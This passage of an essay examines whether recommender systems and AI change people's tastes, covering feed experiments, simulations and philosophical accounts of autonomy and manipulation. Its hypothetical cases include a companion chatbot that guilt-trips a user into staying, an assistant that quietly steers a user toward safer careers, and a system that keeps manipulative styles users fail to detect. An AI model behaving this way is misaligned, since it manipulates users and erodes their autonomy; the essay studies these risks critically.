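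But it is hard to record everything a person has seen. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, compared readers' clicks with a log of the articles the service had shown them. The clicks and the log matched on the same day in about 11 percent of cases, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance. The log covers only part of what readers see, so even the first column of our table may be wrong.

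Many recommender systems also rely on economists' assumption that preferences are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that several well-known algorithms do so. When a user's clicks change, such an algorithm updates its estimate of her tastes in the same way whether her tastes have changed or the old estimate was wrong. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) notes that a system learns whether someone likes something by recommending it, and the recommendation may itself change what that person likes.

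### An experiment that could answer the question

A better test would have five steps:

1. Randomly assign volunteers to a feed with 30 crime videos in every 100 or a feed with 60, and leave them on it for several months.
2. Delete what the system learned about them in that time, and put everyone on the same feed for a month. This gives moods, novelty and short-lived habits time to fade.
3. Away from the platform, offer everyone the same ten films, described in the same neutral words and listed in random order.
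4. Give everyone the same crime film, whatever they chose, and ask how much they enjoyed it.
5. Ask how much they would mind if nobody made crime films any more, and check what they believe about the films on offer.

As in the book experiment, a difference in both choices and enjoyment would suggest a change of taste, provided the two groups have the same beliefs about the films. If the people who saw more crime videos choose more crime films but don't enjoy them more, the feed may only have made the genre more familiar.

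Several things could still go wrong.

| Problem | How it could mislead | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-out | People who dislike crime videos quit the feed that has more of them | Survey the people who left too |
| Spillovers | Clicks in one group help to train the model that selects videos for the other | Train a separate model for each group |
| An adapting system | The two feeds stay different after the first stage because the system has learned from it | Delete the data, or stop retraining |
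| Non-compliance | People change their settings or watch crime videos elsewhere | Track viewing, and compare the groups as first assigned |
| Familiarity | People choose a film because they recognize it | Offer films that neither feed has featured |

Drop-out alone can make tastes appear to change. Suppose each group has 100 people, 20 of whom prefer crime films. If 20 of the other 80 quit the feed with more crime videos, the share of that group who prefer crime films rises from 20 percent to 25 percent (20 of 80), although nobody's tastes have changed. Spillovers usually hide part of any difference instead, because they make the two groups' feeds more alike.

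Academics rarely control a live recommender system, but some now do. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that has sent its subscribers a personalized daily newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Subscribers, who have agreed to take part in research, rate their interest in 14 topics on a five-point scale and can change their ratings at any time. A researcher could send more science news to randomly chosen subscribers for six months and see whether their stated interest in science rises. But the newsletter is only a small part of what anyone reads, so an effect might be hard to detect.

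### Ratings that pull later ratings

Some of the earliest experimental evidence comes from three laboratory experiments that Adomavicius and co-authors reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In two of them, people rated television programs immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved toward the rating the system displayed, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed number. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just copying a number they had recently seen.

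The effect has proved difficult to remove. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tried other ways of displaying ratings and found that graphical designs reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The same group reports in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* that seeing the average rating from other users distorts people's own ratings in much the same way. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* reports that correcting the ratings afterward also works poorly, probably because the effect varies from person to person and from item to item.

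These findings suggest that ratings are an unreliable measure of taste. Suppose someone would normally give a program three stars but, after seeing the app's prediction of four and a half, gives it three and a half. The app may then treat her rating as partly confirming its prediction and recommend more programs of that kind.

It is less clear whether the displayed rating changed what she likes. She may have treated it as evidence of the program's quality, which would be a change of belief, or as a hint about how to use the scale. She may also have enjoyed the program more because she expected to. To find out whether her tastes had changed, the researchers would have had to offer her a choice of programs weeks later, without showing any ratings.

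### What exposure experiments measure

Other experiments change what people see and record what they then choose. The best-known one about music is Music Lab, from 2006. Luo and co-authors, whose paper is discussed below, cite it as evidence that small social cues can build up into arbitrary differences in success. If a song becomes a hit because listeners can see that others chose it, its success doesn't prove that anyone came to like that kind of music.

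*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a much larger experiment on Netflix. The researchers assigned users to eight groups of about a million people each for five weeks. In each group, they randomly replaced some recommendations with titles from a chosen category, such as films instead of series or unscripted shows instead of scripted ones. Because chance determined who saw more of a category, the researchers could measure how much recommending a title increases viewing of it.

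The Netflix study was not designed to measure changes in taste, since people chose from different menus throughout. If the viewers who saw more unscripted shows still watched more of them a month later, we would also need to know whether Netflix was still recommending more of them.

### When the system learns from the experiment

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, show how easily a change in the system can look like a change in its users. The experiment took place in spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave these videos a small ranking boost for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user as soon as one of the reminders appeared in her feed.

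The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 percent more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher.

Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data to correct the error. The reminders produced new data, and the system changed those users' feeds. This explanation does not require the celebrities to have given people a taste for watching videos at night.

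Their main evidence comes from splitting viewing into two parts, as in our click example:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played.

The table applies this to their averages for the eight weeks after the campaign. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Category | Change in videos recommended | Change in videos played | Implied change in the share played |
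|---|---|---|---|
| Games | +6.8% | +8.8% | +1.9% |
| Anime | +4.2% | +4.5% | +0.2% |
| Sports | +3.6% | +4.3% | +0.6% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +2.1% | +3.3% | +1.1% |

In all four categories, most of the extra viewing happened because the feed showed more videos of that kind. But people also played a larger share of the videos they were shown, as they did in almost every category on the platform, so their tastes may also have changed. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had become better at picking videos within each category, like the app that learns to show heists instead of murders.

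Luo and colleagues point out that the system increased its recommendations most in categories related to celebrity entertainment, but the share played didn't rise significantly more in those categories than in others. If the celebrities had awakened an interest in related videos, the share played should have risen most there. Live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking system doesn't select, gained no viewers, so people had probably not just grown fonder of the app. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out that explanation.

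The calculation also credits the system with every extra video recommended, even though recommendations respond to what people watch. If someone acquired a new taste for games during the campaign, the system would show her more of them, and the table would look much the same. The platform could have separated the two explanations by deleting the data from the campaign week for a random half of the users who received the boost. The lasting effect would disappear for that half if the system's learning had caused it, and persist if the users' tastes had changed.

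Whether a feed reveals a taste or creates it matters for judging welfare. If the person already had the taste, her earlier and later tastes agree, and we can use them to judge the new feed. If the feed created the taste, we have to choose between her earlier and later tastes.

### Turning a feed's algorithm on and off

The experiments on political feeds measure opinions, which depend on beliefs as well as tastes, but they provide some of the best evidence of whether a feed has lasting effects. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. The researchers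 knew which feed each person had used before, so they could study turning the algorithm on separately from turning it off.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
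| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people followed. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists, so they would still see their posts in a chronological feed. A chronological feed would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for people who had never switched.

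A lasting effect can therefore come from the accounts a user follows as well as from a change in her preferences. If she still gives immigration a high priority months later, her values may have changed, or she may be reading new claims about immigration every day from accounts she still follows. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could do so by having all participants follow the same accounts for a few weeks before the final survey.

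The result also has some ordinary weaknesses. Only about 1,200 people were in the comparison that tested turning the algorithm on. They had all used the chronological feed beforehand, which isn't the default, and people who choose it may react differently from others. The researchers found similar effects after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7 percent versus 20.9 percent), and about 85 percent of participants said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed.

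The difference between turning an algorithm on and turning it off may help explain some older results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, these users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes two related experiments. In one, people saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and in the other they saw fewer reshared posts, but neither change reduced polarization.

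All three studies changed the feeds of people who had already been using the platforms. They are good evidence that such changes don't quickly reverse people's opinions, but weaker evidence that the feeds hadn't influenced those opinions in the first place.

The type of content may also matter. In a later experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in users' feeds, and this did change how users felt about the other side. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain suggested that changing how much hostility people see has more effect than changing which political side they hear from. The expert also cautioned that the experiment ran at the height of the 2024 election campaign and measured only short-term effects.

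### What a null result can rule out

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. The researchers varied how politically slanted the site's recommendations were and found little effect on people's attitudes. This is good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations doesn't make people much more extreme.

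But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Many had presumably used the real YouTube for years, so a short session could add little to that exposure. Liu, Baum and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

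Suppose a feed raises the share of people who pick a crime film, when given a neutral choice of films, from 20 to 22 percent. Researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. With 500 in each, the margin of error would be about five percentage points in either direction, and they would probably report no significant effect. Yet on a platform with 400 million daily users, like the one in the Chinese experiment, two percentage points would be 8 million people.

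A null result is more informative when it is precise. If turning X's algorithm off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable would have fallen by about 5.5 points. The estimated fall was 1 point, and the published p-value implies a plausible range from a 3.6-point fall to a 1.6-point rise. A fall of 5.5 points is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible. The comparison is not conclusive, because turning the algorithm on could have raised the share by anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

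As with Kanwal and Tran's formula, an average can hide changes that cancel out. For example, a crime feed might give some people a taste for the genre and make others sick of it. Researchers can look for this by checking whether tastes become more spread out in one group than in the other.

Experiments can also be too short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last from three days to three months. Facebook, for example, once removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the system that ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

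The participants considered such reversals rare. In 95 percent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months. This is some reason to trust short experiments on how much people use a platform, although an effect can grow or shrink without changing direction. But we can't assume that tastes follow the same pattern, since a taste for opera may take years to form, while a habit of checking an app may form in days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, even for the outcomes that platforms already measure.

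Most of the null results also don't address changes in tastes. The studies of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram measured political views, and a feed could change what someone enjoys watching or how she wants to spend her evenings without changing her views on immigration.

### Why simulations cannot settle the question

Simulations avoid the cost of long experiments, but they need a rule for how tastes change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), a simulated user's tastes develop according to

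πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γf(πₜ, vₜ) + εₜ,

where πₜ represents her tastes at time t, vₜ is the item the system recommends, f is the effect of seeing it, γ controls the size of that effect, and εₜ is random noise. One version of f is based on the "mere-exposure" effect, in which people come to like things because they have seen them often.

Suppose a simulated user's taste for crime videos starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each one she sees moves it by a point. After 20 videos, her taste will be 70 if the rule is that people come to like what they see often, or 30 if the rule is that they tire of it. The researcher chose the rule, as with Carroll and colleagues' simulated users, so the simulation can't show which one real people follow. It can still help researchers work out what each rule would lead to, and therefore what to look for in an experiment.

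Some researchers base their simulations on real behavior. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed by assuming that people would see posts from the accounts they had retweeted in the previous month. In about a third of the months it covers, the chronological feed increases engagement. In the experiment on X, by contrast, turning on the algorithmic feed increased engagement. The two studies cover different users and periods, so both could be right, but the direction of a simulated effect can depend on which month the data come from.

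*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) checks its model with hundreds of real people whose activity kept changing the rankings. This is better than simulation alone. But extreme items can rise in such a ranking just because the people who already like them click more, so this rise is not evidence that anyone's views have changed.

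Language models can now simulate the users of a recommender system. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) uses 1,000 simulated users, each based on a real person's rating history. A language model infers the person's age, occupation and personality from the history, then browses, clicks and rates as that person might. In one test, the simulated users had to identify which films their human counterparts had rated. When the counterparts had rated half of the films shown, the simulated users were right 79 percent of the time.

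Bougie and Watanabe also had to tell the simulated users how picky to be, because language models tend to be too positive. This correction makes sense for predicting ratings. But if a simulated user grows fonder of crime films after seeing many of them, we need to know whether people would do the same or whether the change comes from the model's positive bias. The model may also have learned about the mere-exposure effect from psychology textbooks and be reproducing it.

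Matching people's past behavior more closely wouldn't remove this problem. People could only rate what they had come across, so their histories mix taste with exposure, just as clicks do. One simulation might assume that a user's tastes had changed and another that only her feed had, and both could reproduce her history perfectly. The two would predict different choices from the neutral list of films, and someone would have to offer the list to real people to find out which was right.

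## Which changes of preference count as a person's own

Suppose researchers offered people the neutral list of films and found that a feed had given them a taste for crime films. An economist would still have to decide whether to judge their welfare by that taste. A person's earlier and later tastes can conflict, and neither always deserves priority. Many philosophers look instead at how she came to have a preference. They hold that we should defer to her preferences because they are her own, and that some kinds of influence can make them less her own.

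The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that don't come from manipulation or distorting outside forces. This can't require people to invent their own wants, since, as Hayek pointed out, they learn most of them from others. Some learned wants must count and others not. To compare four proposals for telling them apart, we can apply each to the same five people:

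- A music service adds a little jazz to Leo's playlists, and over a year he comes to love it.
- Mia's video feed has learned what keeps her watching. She craves it as soon as she wakes up, and wishes she didn't.
- An AI coach argues with Omar about smoking, using accurate evidence, until he no longer wants to smoke.
- Dana's companion chatbot tells her that it gets lonely when she leaves. She wants its company more every month and is happy about that.
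- Grace wanted to be an architect. Each time she asked her AI assistant for career advice, it recommended something slightly safer. She now wants only to keep her office job, and is content.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. If he lights up anyway, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers adopted his theory as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. By this standard, Omar's wish to avoid cigarettes counts as his own, but Mia's craving doesn't count as hers.

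But an influence can also implant the endorsement. Dana approves of her attachment, but the chatbot may have persuaded her that only weak people need friends. Checking whether she endorses her endorsement raises the same problem, since the chatbot may have shaped that too. We met the same difficulty when we tried to repair the first welfare theorem.

Greenspan discusses Frankfurt's later idea of "wholehearted" identification, which resolves any conflict among a person's higher-level desires and so ends the series of checks. But a thorough manipulator would leave no conflict to resolve, and Dana has no doubts. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He thought that once someone identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter what caused her to do so. Everyone's endorsements have outside causes, and he saw no reason to treat a manipulator as a special kind of cause.

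I find this hard to accept, because it would reward a company for influencing a person more. Mia's craving currently fails the test because she regrets it. If the feed also made her proud of watching six hours a day, her craving would pass.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who had held a similar theory, dropped the requirement that a person identify with her desires. He came to think that what matters, among other things, is her capacity to ask whether she does. This is a better test for Dana. We would want to know whether she can still seriously consider whether she is too attached to the chatbot, whatever she decides.

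### A history the person could accept

John Christman answers the problem of implanted endorsement by looking at how a desire developed. His main condition, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she was paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Christman also requires that nothing impaired her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

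Omar passes easily, since he followed every argument. Leo probably wouldn't mind learning how jazz got into his playlists. Dana might mind if she learned that the company had tested hundreds of farewell messages and kept the ones that made users stay.

This condition seems to rule out preferences that come from an ordinary upbringing. Suppose a girl's parents raise her to value hard work. At six she might have resisted, but mostly because she disliked homework. At thirty she will judge her upbringing by the values it gave her, but so will someone whose parents indoctrinated him. If we require approval from a point of view that nobody has influenced, no one's preferences will qualify.

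Defenders can reply that a test of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, or it can't explain why we normally let them run their own lives, so it shouldn't require a perfect history. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) examines Christman's idea of "non-alienation," which roughly means that a person can reflect on how she acquired a trait without coming to feel that it is foreign to her. Parents who let a child ask questions and meet people who live differently will usually pass on values that meet this standard, while parents who punish every doubt may leave the child unable to apply it. This seems right, but it means that whether a value is a person's own depends a good deal on her present ability to reflect, as well as on her past.

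Non-alienation also improves on the original condition when a bad method produces a preference the person welcomes. A pianist might have resisted her teacher's bullying if she had understood it as a child, yet now regard her love of the piano as entirely her own.

In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the worry that such tests assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Grace, for instance, could hardly reconstruct two years of small suggestions from memory. AI has an advantage over parents and friends here, because the company may have a record of every suggestion. The record could show Grace that her assistant proposed a safer plan 40 times and a more ambitious one twice. That wouldn't prove that the advice changed her mind, but it would give her something to reflect on.

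### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain what he called adaptive preferences. He meant that people stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing, because wanting it is painful. Von Weizsäcker uses the same phrase for tastes that come to favor whatever a person already has, and he regards this as mostly harmless.

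Elster distinguished adaptive preferences, like that of the fox who stops wanting grapes it can't reach, from preferences people form by deliberately learning to be content or through experience. A woman who prefers the village after trying both city and village life may keep that preference when she is free to live in either, whereas the fox would probably want the grapes again if it could reach them.

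Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They began to protest and demand better services only after a government program gave them information and a chance to discuss their situation. Nussbaum doesn't think it is always bad for people to adjust their wants to what they can get. She thinks it is good, for example, that children who want to fly like birds get over it. She therefore judges an adjustment partly by what the person has learned to do without, such as health, education or a say in politics.

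Calling a preference adaptive can insult the person who holds it. Elizabeth Barnes (2009), in *Disability and Adaptive Preference*, criticizes using this idea to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. The accusation is also hard to answer, because a person's claim to be content may look like further evidence that she has adapted.

Serene Khader replies in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people with adaptive preferences can still be autonomous, and that outsiders should involve them in deciding what, if anything, to change. On this approach, judging a person's preference to be adaptive gives us a reason to offer her better options and discuss them with her. If she then keeps her preference, we have much less reason to doubt it.

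Grace's case differs from the fox's because her assistant only made architecture seem out of reach. If that is why she lost interest, a false belief about her options has really changed her tastes. Telling her the truth might revive her ambition, but it might come too late, since she may now find architects pretentious. Dana's options did get worse, because her friends stopped calling when she stopped seeing them. The chatbot may now be the best company she can get.

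### What counts as manipulation

We could also say that a preference is someone's own unless another person manipulated her into it. This requires a definition of manipulation, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys many. The table gives the main types. The last entry in the right-hand column is my own example.

| Manipulation is | This fits | But it |
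|---|---|---|
| Influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice | Subliminal messages | Misses nagging and guilt trips |
| Any non-rational influence | Playing on someone's fears | Includes dressing up for a job interview |
| Trickery, which induces false beliefs or unsuitable emotions | Making someone feel guilty for no reason | Misses nagging and emotional blackmail |
| Pressure that falls short of coercion | Sulking until someone gives in | Misses misdirection |
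| Influence by someone who doesn't care whether it reveals good reasons | A feed that promotes whatever works | May include cheerful music in a shop |

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential of these accounts and says it avoids counterexamples that undermined definitions based on hidden influence or on bypassing reason. But it argues that the account "fails where it matters most."

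Combining trickery and pressure in one definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Robert Noggle (2025) suggests that both work by causing people to make mistakes. Someone who gives in to nagging acts against her better judgment, which is a mistake even if she has no false beliefs.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defined manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The definition can cover both trickery and pressure, but the word "sufficiently" leaves hard cases undecided. Sunstein (2025) doubts that any precise definition captures the ordinary idea. He thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst forms, though laws against manipulation have to draw a line somewhere. Shlomo Cohen (2025) goes further, arguing that manipulation has no sharp boundary. An influence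 can resemble the clearest examples more or less closely, for instance by exploiting a weakness or being hard to see through.

These replies are reasonable, but they mean that manipulation is no longer a simple test of whether a preference is a person's own. Sarah Buss (2005) raises a deeper doubt, arguing that manipulated people still make their own choices and that much manipulation is benign, as in courtship. Those who think manipulation undermines autonomy answer that someone with false beliefs is less able to achieve her own ends, even if she makes her own choices.

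### The five cases compared

In this table, "yes" always counts in favor of treating the preference as the person's own.

| Case | Endorses it on reflection? | Could accept its history? | More than an adjustment to poor options? | Free from manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo, jazz | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless unnoticed influence is enough |
| Mia, the feed | No | Probably not | Yes | No, if playing on a weakness is enough |
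| Omar, smoking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dana, the companion | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful, if her friends have gone | No, since the chatbot uses guilt |
| Grace, ambition | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful, if she thinks architecture is out of reach | Disputed, if nobody intended the change |

Endorsement separates Mia from the others but doesn't help with Dana or Grace, whose changes of taste are the hardest to evaluate. For them, I would rely mainly on whether they could accept how their tastes changed and can still question the tastes they have now. The idea of adaptive preferences is most useful as a warning sign, while definitions of manipulation are better for deciding whether somebody has wronged them.

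If a preference fails these tests, the earlier one doesn't automatically regain its authority. Grace no longer wants to be an architect, and pushing her into it now could make her miserable. It would be better to show her what happened and help her reconsider. A preference that fails the tests can also still matter to a person's welfare. Mia disowns her craving, but she still suffers when she can't satisfy it.

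### What AI adds

Parents, friends and advertisers also shape preferences, but AI systems can keep adapting to one person, so they can learn to pass whatever test we use to decide whether a change is that person's own. Suppose companies ask users to look back on how a chatbot influenced them, and users detect 99 out of 100 manipulative styles of conversation. They would probably see through a salesman who had only one such style. A chatbot that tried 500 such styles and kept those that users approved of would find about five that went undetected.

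Training on approval could have this effect without anyone planning it. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores possible answers for use in training. Although its own training was meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to those with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers add that users who like such answers may just want to defer to somebody, which isn't always bad for them.

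A commercial interest behind a preference doesn't by itself make the preference any less a person's own, but she might object to that part of its history. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most readers who had kept their book still kept it after learning which books were sponsored, so many people may not mind. But people may care more about the motives behind a friendship than about those behind a free e-book.

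The influence may also be unintended. An algorithm that tests thousands of notifications and keeps the ones that bring people back may end up sending guilt trips that no employee wrote. Some philosophers say that only beings with intentions can manipulate, while others hold the designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent such influence. This dispute matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether to judge Grace's welfare by her new preference, since her ambitions would have shrunk in the same way if somebody had planned it.

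Companies might reply that some influence is unavoidable, because a feed has to show something. *The Ethics of Manipulation* answers a similar defense of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

Finally, one system may influence millions of people in the same direction. The women in Nussbaum's example began to protest after they could compare their lives with an alternative. If everyone in Grace's office uses the same assistant, she may see no one who has kept their ambitions, and her own loss of ambition will seem normal. Von Weizsäcker accepts preferences as a guide to welfare even when other people have influenced them, provided that the influences compete and none has a monopoly. Two assistants from rival companies would not meet this condition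 if both favored safe advice.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Some recent work on AI treats these questions as a single problem of deciding which changes in people's values are legitimate. As with Maya's liking for birds, better information can't always settle it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that when someone's values themselves change, the new preferences may be in no sense more informed or rational than the old ones.

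The 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that gave Grace only what she wanted at 18 would not cause illegitimate changes, but it might prevent legitimate ones.

The distinction also affects how engineers train these systems. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgments shift over time. If their later answers reflect better-formed views, engineers should give those answers more weight, but if they are just answering inconsistently, a method that tolerates random errors would work better. The same series of answers might fit either explanation, so the paper argues that engineers need to understand why preferences change.

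Sharma and colleagues make a person's own values the standard, defining them as deep principles that guide her across many situations. They argue that each person must discover these values for herself, so an AI system that replaces her value judgments with its own may disempower her even if the intent is good. This standard works for someone who drops a principle under pressure in a single conversation, but it is harder to apply to Grace, whose principles may have changed along with her ambitions.

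Another test to apply while a change is happening is whether the person can slow, stop or redirect it. Leo can skip the jazz, and Omar can end the argument. Mia has tried to stop and can't. Dana can leave, but the chatbot makes her feel guilty for doing so. Grace never knew there was anything to stop. The test is practical because a company can build in the controls and check whether people use them. But control protects people only while they still want to use it, and some good changes require giving it up for a while, as when an addict enters a clinic that won't let him leave for a week.

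### Whether consent in advance is enough

We accept that a clinic may change an addict's preferences because the addict agreed to treatment. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues draw attention to people's preferences about how their own preferences change, and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. Asking for consent in advance would be one way to respect such preferences.

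Consent can justify methods that would otherwise be objectionable. If Omar asks his coach to nag him, he has little reason to complain about the nagging. Consent isn't always necessary, though. Leo never agreed to acquire a taste for jazz, but few people would say the music service wronged him.

Consent isn't always sufficient either. Dana can't tell which of her preferences might change, or how much, from a line in the terms of service saying that a chatbot "may affect your preferences". Even a detailed warning might not help, since, as with Paul's vampires, she can't know what the new life is like until she has it. The company may also have manipulated her into agreeing, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid.

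Even if Dana's first agreement was fully informed, she can withdraw it only if she wants to, and the chatbot is changing what she wants. Asking her to renew her consent every month would protect her less and less. She could instead set limits at the start, for example by naming a friend who can suspend her account for two weeks if she stops going out, much as Parfit's young Russian relied on his wife. This would give some authority to a person whose wants the chatbot hasn't changed, but it would also let Dana's earlier self restrict her later self, who may have good reasons for staying in.

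Consent of this kind works best when people can describe the change beforehand, as Omar easily could. But Grace only asked for career advice. Nobody foresaw that the answers would lower her ambitions, so nobody could have asked for her consent.

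## Welfare standards that do not rest on preferences

Grace's assistant lowered her ambitions without her consent, and neither her old preferences nor her new ones seem a reliable guide to how well her life is going. We could instead ask how she feels, what she is able to do, which good things her life contains, or how many options she has. Economists and philosophers have developed each of these into a welfare standard. To compare the standards, we need to know whether AI can also shape what each one measures, who decides what it includes, and whether using it means overruling people's own judgment.

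### Asking people how they feel

In surveys of reported well-being, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives, often on a scale from 0 to 10, or say how often they have recently felt happy or anxious. The economist Richard Layard is the best-known defender of using the answers to guide policy. People score their own lives, so no outsider has to say what makes a life good, although researchers still choose the questions and decide how to combine the answers.

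Judging welfare by happiness can mean overruling people's choices, because happiness isn't all they care about. A doctor who volunteers in a war zone may expect to feel worse than she would at home and still think the work is worth it, but by this standard her choice is a mistake.

AI can raise reported satisfaction by lowering what people expect. Suppose Grace rates her working life at 6 + h − e, where h is how good her job is and e is how good a job she expects. When she hoped to be an architect, h was 6 and e was 8, so her rating was 4. After two years of cautious advice from an AI, h has fallen to 5 because she turned down a promotion, but e has fallen to 4. Her rating has risen to 7 even though her job is worse.

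Her contentment is real and worth something. But under this rating, her assistant gets as much credit for lowering her expectations by a point as for improving her job by a point, and lowering expectations may be much easier. Answers to questions about recent feelings depend less on expectations, but people tend to give too much weight to their latest mood, which a chatbot could brighten just before the survey.

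### Paying people to leave social media

Experiments with social media suggest that what people would pay for a product and how it makes them feel can diverge. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) studied people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They reported higher well-being and spent more time offline, including with family and friends and watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. After the experiment, they used Facebook less and valued it less.

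Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran two much larger experiments before the 2020 election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. They offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

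Six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, roughly enough to move the median person to the 52nd percentile. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review they cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

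If a user would leave Facebook only for money, an economist who relies on her choices will count five extra weeks without it as a loss to her. Judged by her mood, it is probably a small gain. Someone who trusts people's choices has several replies:

- Users care about more than their mood. They may accept feeling slightly worse in return for knowing the news and keeping in touch.
- The 2020 experiments included only people who would leave for $25 a week, so they left out those who valued the platforms most.
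- Most of the time people saved by leaving Facebook, and all the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The experiments therefore mostly compare these platforms with other apps and tell us little about life offline.

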